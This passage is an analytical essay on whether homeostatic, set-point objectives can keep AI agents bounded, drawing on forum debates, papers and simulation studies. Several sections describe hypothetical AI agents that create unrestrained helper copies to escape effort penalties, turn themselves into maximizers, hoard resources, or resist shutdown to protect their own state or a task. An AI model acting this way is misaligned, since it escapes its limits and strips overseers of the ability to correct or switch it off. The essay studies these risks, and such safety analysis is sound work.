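Suppose an agent needs one day's supplies per day and keeps a reserve in case it runs out. If each extra day of supplies halves the risk of running out, the reserve stays modest however cheap storage becomes, because a thousandfold fall in cost adds only 10 days. If the risk is 1/n for a reserve of n days, the same fall in cost makes the reserve about 32 times as large.

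Halving is the right assumption if a shortage has an even chance of ending each day. The risk falls more slowly if shortages that last twice as long are only half as common, as might be true of wars or droughts. It also falls more slowly if the agent doesn't know the daily chance of a shortage ending and regards every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Its risk of running out is then 1/(n + 1), almost the same as in the last column. An agent in an unfamiliar world may therefore seek a much larger reserve than one that knows what to expect.

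People save money for similar reasons. In *Buffer-Stock Saving and the Life Cycle/Permanent Income Hypothesis* (1997), the economist Christopher Carroll modelled households that have uncertain incomes and would rather spend now than later. They aim for a certain ratio of wealth to income, saving when they are below it because they fear a bad year and spending when they are above it because they are impatient. This regulates their reserve, but if the households are patient enough, the model has no target and their wealth can keep growing relative to their income. An AI agent with a discount factor close to 1 plans far ahead, so it has little impatience to restrain it.

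Pihlakas says that protection against future risks may be an open-ended objective, and relies on diminishing returns to restrain it. But returns diminish in both columns of the table. When the risk is 1/n, the thousandth day of reserve lowers the expected loss by only about 0.001, and the agent still stores it if doing so sacrifices no more than that. His argument works better while the agent has other unmet needs, because each extra day of reserve then takes time from something more urgent. An agent that can do many things at once lacks this restraint.

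### Stopping when the risk is low enough

A different reply is that an agent can stop preparing when a risk becomes small enough. It appears in *faul sname's shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous writer on the web forum LessWrong. The writer prefers homeostatic agents as partners because it is easier to predict when they will turn on someone. A thirsty agent is dangerous to a person who stands between it and water, whereas a maximizer might cooperate for decades and then betray its partner for 0.01% more paperclips.

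Another participant asked whether such agents would try to reduce the future probability of losing their balance. If so, the participant argued, they are maximizers "under a paper-thin disguise", and if not, they can't be very powerful. The thread's author replied that an agent could act only when it predicts that something will go outside acceptable bounds. It would try to lower a risk that is above some threshold, not to make every risk as small as possible.

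This reply changes the result for reserves. Suppose the agent stops storing supplies once its risk of running out is no more than 1%. It stores 7 days' supplies if each day's supplies halve the risk, and 100 days' if the risk is 1/n when n days' supplies are stored. Cheaper storage changes neither number, but a lower threshold raises both. If the threshold is one in a million, the agent stores 20 days' supplies in the first case and a million days' in the second.

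A threshold also doesn't specify how the agent should reach it. Suppose that buying some extra flour would reduce a bakery's risk of running out from 2% to 1%, and that taking over every mill in the country would reduce it to almost nothing. Both actions meet the threshold. An agent designed only to meet the threshold has no reason to choose the smaller action, so it also needs a penalty for the resources it uses and for its effects on other people.

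### Handing the work to a helper

Penalizing effort might not stop an agent from taking over the mills, because the agent could delegate the work. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes this argument in a comment on Pihlakas's post. He imagines an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It wouldn't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty, but it could rent a server, copy its own program onto it and delete the part that makes the copy lazy. The copy would then work tirelessly to make the paperclips safer, with almost no further effort from the original.

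Byrnes compares this with a person who can't concentrate well enough to hold down a desk job and takes a stimulant to get out of debt. He also doubts that other goals would help, because an agent that would rather have lunch than build a fortress can have lunch while its helper builds it.

Penalizing effort may be a poor safeguard, because it limits what an agent does itself but can give it a reason to create a helper that acts without limit. Suppose the agent would lose 1,000 points if it lost the paperclips, and each act of guarding them halves the risk but carries a 1-point penalty for effort. If the agent works alone, it performs nine acts and stops, with a total expected loss of about 11 points. If it can create a tireless helper in three acts, its expected loss falls to about 3 points, and the helper never has a reason to stop.

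Pihlakas agrees that this could happen, but he disputes the assumption that delegation carries no penalty, since the agent would be responsible for whatever its helper did. In the example, his reply works if the agent counts the helper's effort as its own. Creating the helper and having it perform the same nine acts then carries a penalty of about 14, so the agent does the work itself. If it did create a helper, it would want the helper to stop after nine acts. But if the agent counts less than about 70% of the helper's effort, delegating still carries the smaller penalty.

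Pihlakas is partly thinking of legal responsibility, which is a weaker constraint than an objective that includes the helper's actions. A court's penalty matters to an agent only if it expects somebody to discover what the helper did and to be able to punish the agent for it. The objective applies even if the agent expects nobody to find out.

Pihlakas also says that a homeostatic agent should stop because it has reached its target, not because it dislikes work. This is a fair correction to Byrnes's example, but it removes the restraint that disliking work would provide and doesn't replace it. An agent that doesn't mind effort doesn't need a helper and can build the fortress itself, if it values extra certainty at all. Pihlakas answers that a helper should respect the agent's other needs and recognize that walls have diminishing returns.

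His most useful reply to the paperclip example is that a customer who orders 100 paperclips probably wants to take them away, so the agent has no reason to keep 100 in the bin forever. If the objective ends when the customer collects the order, so does the agent's reason to guard the bin. Many jobs have a natural handover like this, but some, such as keeping a hospital's power on, do not.

### Whether restraint would survive

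Armstrong (2011) argued earlier, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that a restrained agent might remove its own restraint. His agent needs only a certain expected score. If the target is an expected 9 paperclips, it can stop when it is 90% sure of having made 10. But a maximizer would do at least as well, so becoming one may be an easy way for the agent to reach its target.

A commenter on Armstrong's post gave the example of Sally, who has a target of 9 paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, but can refuse them and take 10 instead. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, which gives her an expected total of only 8.5. If she first changed herself into a maximizer, she would refuse the 9 and take 10, raising her expected total to exactly 9. She therefore has to change the kind of agent she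 is to meet her target.

The argument doesn't apply directly to Pihlakas's agent. Sally thinks 10 paperclips are better than 9 but settles for less. If her score fell when she went over 9, she would have no reason to aim for 10. Another commenter made a similar proposal, and Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded score. Both points are correct, and together they narrow the danger. A homeostatic agent has no reason to build a helper that makes endless paperclips, because the surplus would lower its score. It may have a reason to build one that endlessly gathers steel or money, or guards the bin, because its objective doesn't penalize any of those. Another comment describes a "resource-gathering minion" that keeps working after the agent that built it is satisfied.

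Yudkowsky and Soares think that restraint would be unstable in any very capable AI. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, a page of their supplement, they imagine a very lazy person who discovers an easy way to create a harder-working mind. Even someone who didn't especially dislike work might find creating the mind no more trouble than doing the job. A lazy AI might also remove its own laziness if that took little effort.

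Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether training could keep an AI's behavior within limits. Developers could give an AI many practice problems and penalize it for doing too much, working too hard or persisting too long. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that companies would do so, because tenacious agents are more profitable. They also predict that the training would produce only a superficial fix, which would fail as the AI became able to modify itself and do things like cure cancer. They argue that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable plan than pushing it only a little and never building anything that pushes harder.

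This is a prediction, and its main support is the claim that research on the problem keeps reaching the same conclusion. It is plausible for an AI restrained by separate rules about effort, excess and helpers, since each rule can leave a gap. It is less convincing for an AI that counts all the effects of its decisions, because those effects include what its helpers do, so helpers need no separate rule. Nobody has shown how to train an AI to do that reliably, especially when the effects are distant or hard to see.

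The thread on homeostatic agents also contains a reason to doubt that training would produce a strong long-term ambition. If such an ambition rarely changes what an agent does, training will seldom reward it, so it should remain weak and unsophisticated. This argument is strongest for agents trained on short tasks. Training on long, difficult projects would reward planning and persistence much more often, though it wouldn't necessarily reward an unlimited want.

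### When Premise 3 holds

Premise 3 is false as a general claim, because the agent with the faint want regulates its main need perfectly and still uses everything it can get. But it can be true of a particular agent, such as one that keeps 50 loaves on a bakery's shelves.

An agent with limited needs will stay within limits only if all its other preferences are also limited, or if the drawbacks of acting on them always outweigh the benefits to the agent. For example, an agent running a bakery might have a slight preference for higher takings. This might have no effect while the agent can only order flour, but the agent might spend most of its time increasing takings once it can easily set up companies. Its targets also have to be low enough for it to meet them without taking what other people need.

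The baker has to accept that the shelves will sometimes be empty. An agent that tolerates empty shelves one day in a hundred can eventually stop preparing, but one that must make them as rare as possible will always have a reason to add another warehouse. Finally, the agent has to treat its helpers' actions as its own. Otherwise it could stop at 50 loaves while software it had set up kept buying flour.

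A weak agent may meet these conditions by default, because acting takes it a lot of effort and it can't build a capable helper. One commenter on Pihlakas's post recommends his design for agents of about human ability that can't make many copies of themselves. A much more capable agent can act with little effort and make helpers easily, so its objective has to include the penalties and thresholds that keep it within limits.

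## Whether regulation carries over from animals to engineered agents

A robot vacuum cleaner could regulate two quantities, the dirt on the floor and the charge in its battery. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) likens a low battery to hunger and treats a Roomba's return to its charger as restoring homeostasis. Premise 4 is that engineers can give an artificial agent this form of objective and it will work as it does in animals. But an animal's set points are for its own body, while most of what people want from a machine, such as a clean floor, is outside the machine. An engineer therefore has to decide whose variables the agent should regulate.

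### Regulating the machine or its task

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) proposes that machines should regulate themselves. Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without specifying whose goals. Man and Damasio think that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its own overarching goal, as living things do. HSE University's *What Can Make Robots More Human-like?*, a report on a lecture by Damasio, adds that robots must become vulnerable to resemble humans; a machine that cannot be harmed has nothing of its own to regulate.

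Supporters expect such machines to cope better with surroundings their designers didn't foresee. They also hope to avoid inventing a new reward for every task, since the machine's needs would supply one. In *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, Kelkar (2021) suggests that the effort to postpone death is one of the forces behind human creativity, industriousness and morality, and doubts that artificial agents could acquire these qualities without aiming to preserve themselves. This is speculation, and the wish to stay alive has also driven people to steal and kill.

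Kelkar extends regulation from the body to thought, treating a career goal, a habit and even the intention to raise a hand as variables with targets, because reaching the target feels good. Hunger and a resolution to fast are then the same kind of variable, so the agent can weigh one against the other. But this definition is so broad that a maximizer's plan to build another factory also counts as homeostatic, so the term no longer distinguishes limited goals from unlimited ones. The agent would also form new targets from experience, so the designer would choose only its initial targets. Kelkar outlines such an agent but does not implement one.

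Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, puts the idea in a more practical form. The machine monitors variables such as its energy, its temperature and the strain on its motors. Each has a preferred range, and the machine incurs a cost c when any of them leaves that range. Its reward is

r = r_task − λc

where r_task is what it earns from its task and λ sets how much its own condition matters. The cost can rise faster on one side of the range than on the other, as it would have to for body temperature.

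Candia-Rivera suggests that this formula may prevent success at the task from making up for a badly disturbed internal state, but whether it does depends on λ. Suppose a job earns 10 points and overheats the motors, which carries a penalty of 4 points multiplied by λ. If λ is 1, the robot gains 6 points overall and does the job. If λ is 3, it would lose 2 points, so it doesn't do the job, but it would do one that earned 20 points and caused the same overheating.

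The formula puts no ceiling on r_task, which is a larger problem for the case for bounded agents. A robot that earns a point for each paperclip would keep its motors cool and its battery charged because that would help it make more paperclips, and it would never stop making them.

Pihlakas sets targets for task outcomes, such as the number of paperclips in an order, so the targets limit the agent's work directly. His agent doesn't need a body. However, the biological evidence supports his version less directly, because it mostly concerns animals that regulate themselves. The reindeer on St Matthew Island, for example, regulated their own eating but not the supply of lichen.

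An agent could also regulate someone else's body. In their review of homeostatic reinforcement learning, Yoshida and colleagues mention work on agents that track one another's internal drives, which may lead them to help one another. A care robot built this way might treat a patient's thirst as if it were its own. Its actions would then have a natural limit, since the patient can drink too much.

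### A motive to stay switched on

The obvious objection to Man and Damasio's proposal is that a machine whose overarching goal is self-preservation has a reason to stop people from switching it off, whatever its task. The paperclip maximizer also has this reason, but only because it can't make paperclips while it is off.

Whether an agent that regulates its body has a motive to stay on depends on how its design scores being switched off. Suppose a robot has a target for its battery charge and a squared penalty for missing it. If it stays on, it expects an average penalty of 0.1 at each of the next 100 steps, or 10 in all. If scoring stops when someone switches the robot off, it does better switched off, because it then has no further penalty. Now suppose the designer counts a robot that is off as 10 units short of charge. Being off then carries a penalty of 100 at every step, or 10,000 in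 all, so the robot has a strong reason to stay on.

Under Keramati and Gutkin's reward, an agent that is 2 units short of food can still earn 4 points by eating, which it would miss if someone switched it off first. At its set point, it can earn nothing more by continuing to run. A designer therefore needs to score being off as a loss only if the machine is meant to protect its own existence.

An agent that regulates a task can also have a motive to resist shutdown. For example, an agent that keeps a hospital's power on may expect the power to fail after its own shutdown. If its objective still counts that failure, it has a reason to resist. That reason disappears if another system takes over the job, but a machine that values its own survival would still have a reason to resist.

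### Homeostatic agents in simulated worlds

Laurencon and colleagues built an agent that lives in a flat, closed world with four resources, each in a fixed place and in unlimited supply. The agent can walk, run, turn, sleep or consume a resource within reach. Moving tires its muscles, and staying awake makes it sleepy. Above one level of muscle fatigue it can't run, above a higher level it can't walk, and if it gets sleepy enough it can only sleep. Its reward at each moment is the rate at which its drive is falling.

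The agent can sense from the start how far it is from its set points, but it has to learn how its body and its world work. One neural network learns to predict the effect of each action. Another learns to estimate the total drive to expect from then on. After training, the agent could find the resource it lacked. The second network's estimates were lowest near whichever resource the agent was short of, so the agent had linked places to needs. Laurencon and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and they deliberately left out standard techniques that improve learning.

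Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, used a more realistic body. Their simulated animal has four legs and eight joints, and it has to learn to walk before it can eat. It lives in a walled field with ten red and ten blue food balls, which supply two imaginary nutrients. A ball raises the matching nutrient by 0.1, and both nutrients fall by 0.00015 at each step of a twentieth of a second, so one ball lasts about half a minute. If either nutrient goes more than 1 unit above or below its target, the animal dies. The reward is

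R = 100(d_now − d_next) − C

where d is the squared distance from the two targets and C is a small cost for leaning over and for effort.

The researchers then gave the trained animals only one kind of food at a time, with the two nutrients in a fixed ratio, as biologists do when they test real animals. An animal on an unbalanced food can't meet both targets and has to compromise. Suppose it needs 10 units of each nutrient, and each portion supplies 2 units of red and 1 of blue. The table shows three compromises that biologists have described.

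| Compromise | Portions | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get as close as possible to the combined target | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Make the excess of red equal the shortage of blue | 6.7 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Meet the target for blue and ignore red | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Yoshida and colleagues produced all three compromises from the same reward by changing the simulated metabolism. The first appeared when the body used up both nutrients, the second when a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other, and the third when the body discarded any of the red nutrient it didn't need. How much an animal ate therefore depended on its body as well as its objective. An engineer who copies only the objective can't assume that the agent will stop where the animal would.

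The first kind of animal ate more than the theory predicts when the food was mostly red. In training, blue balls had supplied only blue nutrient. In the test every ball contained the same mixture, but an animal short of blue apparently kept collecting blue balls, which gave it more and more red. It couldn't correct the mistake because the researchers had switched learning off. It followed a cue that no longer matched its need, like the rats that drank lithium for its salty taste.

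This error could be fatal. On the most lopsided food, each ball supplied four times as much red as blue. By the model's figures, an animal that started on target had to eat between 10 and 27 balls to survive the test, which lasted under seven minutes. Keeping blue on target would have taken 60 balls, and the excess red would have killed the animal long before then. The published averages include only animals that survived, which makes the animals' regulation look somewhat better than it was.

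Yoshida and colleagues report in their review that this kind of learning has also worked on a physical robot. They describe another project that gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete to choose the next action. This arrangement seemed to learn more efficiently than a single learner in complex surroundings, which supports Pihlakas's preference for keeping objectives separate.

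These projects show that an agent can learn from scratch to keep several variables near their targets, including learning how to move its joints. They provide little evidence about whether it would stay moderate if it had more power. The agents couldn't store food, build anything or take anything from anyone, and an agent with a weak but unlimited desire would have behaved in much the same way. A better test would let the agent hoard, keep rivals out of the field or tamper with its own hunger signal.

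### Deciding what counts as too much

The nutrition model has an upper limit because its programmers wrote one. In a real animal, physiology sets the limit. Excess heat coagulates proteins, and excess blood sugar spills into the urine. Nothing comparable happens to a program that keeps proving theorems or earning money.

For some tasks, the customer's needs give designers an upper limit. Someone who orders 100 paperclips has no room for 10,000. A mathematician has no particular number of theorems in mind, so the designer has to limit something else, such as the computing time for each theorem. That would limit the agent's use of resources, but it wouldn't show how much mathematics is good for anyone.

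Profit is harder still, because the owner usually wants more of it. Yoshida and colleagues mention a suggestion that people set themselves financial goals, which then work like set points. An owner could give an agent such a goal, but if the owner raised it whenever the agent reached it, the agent would stop seeking more profit only until the next instruction.

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of what brain research might contribute to the field, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) note that some rewards fade more completely than others in animals. Water stops being rewarding once an animal is no longer thirsty, perhaps because the body can't store much of it. Food never quite stops being rewarding, since the body can store the surplus as fat. They also cite a suggestion that the brain processes money through the same pathways as food.

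If storage explains the difference, it weakens the analogy. Money, data and computing hardware are much easier to store than water, so the things an AI agent would gather resemble the rewards for which animals have the weakest upper limits. Pihlakas similarly argues that instrumental goals are open-ended because an agent can collect resources ahead of time.

Mineault and colleagues nevertheless expect homeostatic drives to help with the paperclip maximizer, because an agent with such drives would get less and less reward from turning the world into paperclips. They write that this would probably prevent a catastrophe. But the reward falls only if the agent has a target for paperclips themselves, since a drive for battery charge or temperature doesn't make the next paperclip less rewarding. Even then, falling rewards aren't enough if the agent gives up almost nothing by acting.

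### Setting the targets

Natural selection has adjusted animals' set points over many generations, and animals with badly wrong set points usually left no offspring. The designer of an agent may have only one attempt. Pihlakas lists wrong targets among the risks of his approach and warns that a bad target for one variable can disturb other variables whose targets are right.

Suppose an agent heats a greenhouse when the air outside is at 10°C, and each unit of fuel warms the greenhouse by one degree. The agent has two targets, a temperature of 20°C and fuel use of 10 units, with a squared penalty for missing either. It can meet both exactly by burning 10 units.

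| Temperature the designer enters | Fuel burned | Resulting temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 10 | 20°C |
| 30°C | 15 | 25°C |
| 200°C | 100 | 110°C |

In the second row, the fuel target is correct, but the agent still misses it by 5 units because it splits the error between the two variables. In the third, an extra zero in a target destroys the crop. The agent stops at 110°C, whereas one that maximized temperature would burn all the fuel it could get. A mistaken target therefore does limited damage if the agent can reach the best compromise, though the limit may be too high to save anything. If the heater can't reach 110°C, the agent has a reason to look for a more powerful one.

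Designers have some advantages over natural selection. They can change a target in minutes, if the agent lets them, and they can test targets in simulation. The simulated animals in the nutrition study trained for up to 150 million steps, or about 87 days of continuous life. Yoshida and colleagues also varied the weights on the two nutrients, from equal weights to 16 times as much on blue. As the weight on blue increased, the animals tolerated larger errors in red, and their behaviour shifted from the first compromise in the table toward the third. A designer could use such trials to choose weights. But even with only two variables, some of the animals with unequal weights died so often on certain foods that the researchers left those results out.

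Mineault and colleagues think that balancing goals is one of the hardest things to engineer. They use Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as an example. The laws tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. An engineer might turn them into one objective by scoring each law and adding up the scores:

L = β₁(Law 1) + β₂(Law 2) + β₃(Law 3)

They say it would be very hard in practice to find weights that satisfy all three laws when they should apply, and that one law would usually dominate. Pihlakas's squared penalties reduce this problem, but the designer still has to choose the weights.

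Animals are much better than current AI systems at balancing competing needs, according to Mineault and colleagues. A thirsty zebra, for example, can decide whether a drink is worth the risk from crocodiles at the waterhole. They attribute this skill to 500 million years in which animals had to feed, flee, fight and mate, and only those that balanced all four had descendants. Current AI systems, they argue, have not undergone comparable selection. If they are right, an animal's set points are easier to copy than the mechanism that decides between them, which nobody can yet specify.

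Training doesn't reliably give an agent the objective its developer intends, so the agent may not adopt even a well-chosen target. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) told two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep quantities near targets in simple text simulations, with ten trials of 100 steps each. The models often did well for tens of steps, then drifted into pushing a quantity further and further past its target, although the feedback penalized them for it.

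### Restraints that software lacks

An animal is limited by its set points and also by its body, which tires, fills up and can be in only one place. An engineer can imitate some of these bodily limits, as Laurencon and colleagues did with fatigue. But their agent's fatigue is a few lines of code that anyone who wanted more work from it could delete, whereas neither a lion nor anyone else can remove the lion's need for sleep.

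Unlike an individual animal, an engineered agent can be copied. If a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent with a target of 100 paperclips, it gets 100,000 paperclips, even though each copy has met its target exactly. A limit on the total has to apply to all the copies together, so each copy needs information about how many paperclips the others have made.

Copying also makes it unclear what a program's body would be. Drexler (2025) points out in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* that one AI system may consist of dozens of models that start up for a task and then disappear. Several copies may also learn from one another's experience. For a robot, "its own condition" plainly means its battery and motors, but for a program spread over many computers it could mean one running copy, all the copies, or the file that stores the model. Each choice would give the program something different to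 protect.

Candia-Rivera avoids the problem by defining internal variables according to their function instead of their physical location. A program's uncertainty about its predictions can then count as part of its internal state. This makes the idea usable in software, as long as the target is an acceptable range of uncertainty. A target of zero could keep the program checking forever.

### Paying for agents that do more

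Developers earn money from systems that do more for their customers, which gives them a reason to raise or remove an agent's limits. Pihlakas concedes that if other developers don't adopt bounded designs, unbounded agents might come to dominate, because his agents seek fewer resources.

Suppose two trading agents each start with $1 million and earn 20% a year. The bounded agent has a target of $1 million and gives its owner everything above that. The other reinvests everything it earns. After 20 years, the bounded agent still controls $1 million and has paid out $4 million, while the other controls about $38 million. If influence depends on what an agent controls, the bounded agent has far less influence.

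This pressure is much weaker for ordinary jobs. A passenger wants a taxi to stop at the right address, and a taxi that kept driving would lose customers. A company can also get a lot of work from bounded agents by giving them one limited job after another. The pressure is strongest where what the customer wants has no clear limit, as in trading or advertising, and a limit would matter most in those uses.

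In a revision of his essay *The Resource Frame* (2026), Drexler notes that dairy cows now produce far more milk than their wild ancestors but depend on people to look after them. A wild cow that made so much milk would have wasted food she needed for herself. Farmers supplied the food and bred from the cows that gave the most, so the old limit on milk production was no longer an advantage. Customers could similarly weaken the limits in AI agents by always choosing the product that does more.

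### Whether AI has the appetites that need limiting

Drexler draws the opposite conclusion from the differences between animals and AI. Animals descend from ancestors that stayed alive long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies everything else they do. Developers instead train an AI model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it does well at predicting text, answering questions or following instructions. Researchers then keep the designs and training methods that work. None of these steps rewards a system for continuing to exist or for gathering resources for its own use.

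Drexler therefore expects AI systems to lack survival drives by default, however intelligent they become. They can work on tasks people give them without having aims of their own between tasks. An organism has to act, grow and reproduce or its line dies out, but people can store an AI system, copy it and start it again. If he is right, AI systems lack the drives that homeostasis is meant to limit, and giving a machine a body to protect could introduce them.

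Drexler allows for several exceptions. Language models learn from text by people who wanted to live and to gain power, so they can imitate those wants. Self-preserving behaviour can also come from training by trial and error in an environment, from a design that keeps a goal active over time, or from a company that uses AI to maximize profit. *The Resource Frame* accepts that an agent with a long-term goal would have reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Drexler objects to the assumption that every capable system has such a goal.

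These exceptions cover much of what worries people about maximizers. The paperclip maximizer resists shutdown because of its goal, without any survival instinct. Drexler's argument is strong against the idea that intelligence produces its own drives, but it offers little reassurance about an agent trained on long projects and left running with an open-ended goal.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich defend a similar position in *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Boudry and Friederich answer that evolution becomes less Darwinian, and less like the process that shaped animals, the more people deliberately direct it. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that the programmed goals of AI systems are narrow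 and tied to a context, unlike the fixed drives of evolved creatures.

This reply depends on people continuing to direct the process, so it is weaker where competition determines which agents are kept. A breeder who wants docile cattle can refuse to breed from an aggressive bull. But if companies keep whichever trading agent makes the most money, nobody is selecting for docility, and an agent that protects its position and accumulates capital may do best. Hendrycks's prediction is more plausible in that market than in a laboratory that examines each model before releasing it.

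Drexler's proposed safeguard is to divide large projects among separate systems, as organizations do, rather than to use set points. Some systems draw up plans, people choose between the plans, other systems carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, and others check the results. The limits would come from outside the agent, like a fence around a cow, and wouldn't depend on its goals. They would still have to hold against an agent that had acquired a goal through one of his exceptions and was trying to get around them.

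Mineault and colleagues propose making AI more like animals by training agents through an artificial version of evolution, which starts with movement, goes on to predators, prey and competition, and ends with cooperation and tool use. They hope the agents will learn to balance goals as animals do, and compare the process to domestication. If Drexler is right about where survival drives come from, the predator stage could create them, because agents would do well there by staying alive. Designers could reduce this risk by scoring agents on how well they balance several tasks, and not on whether they survive.
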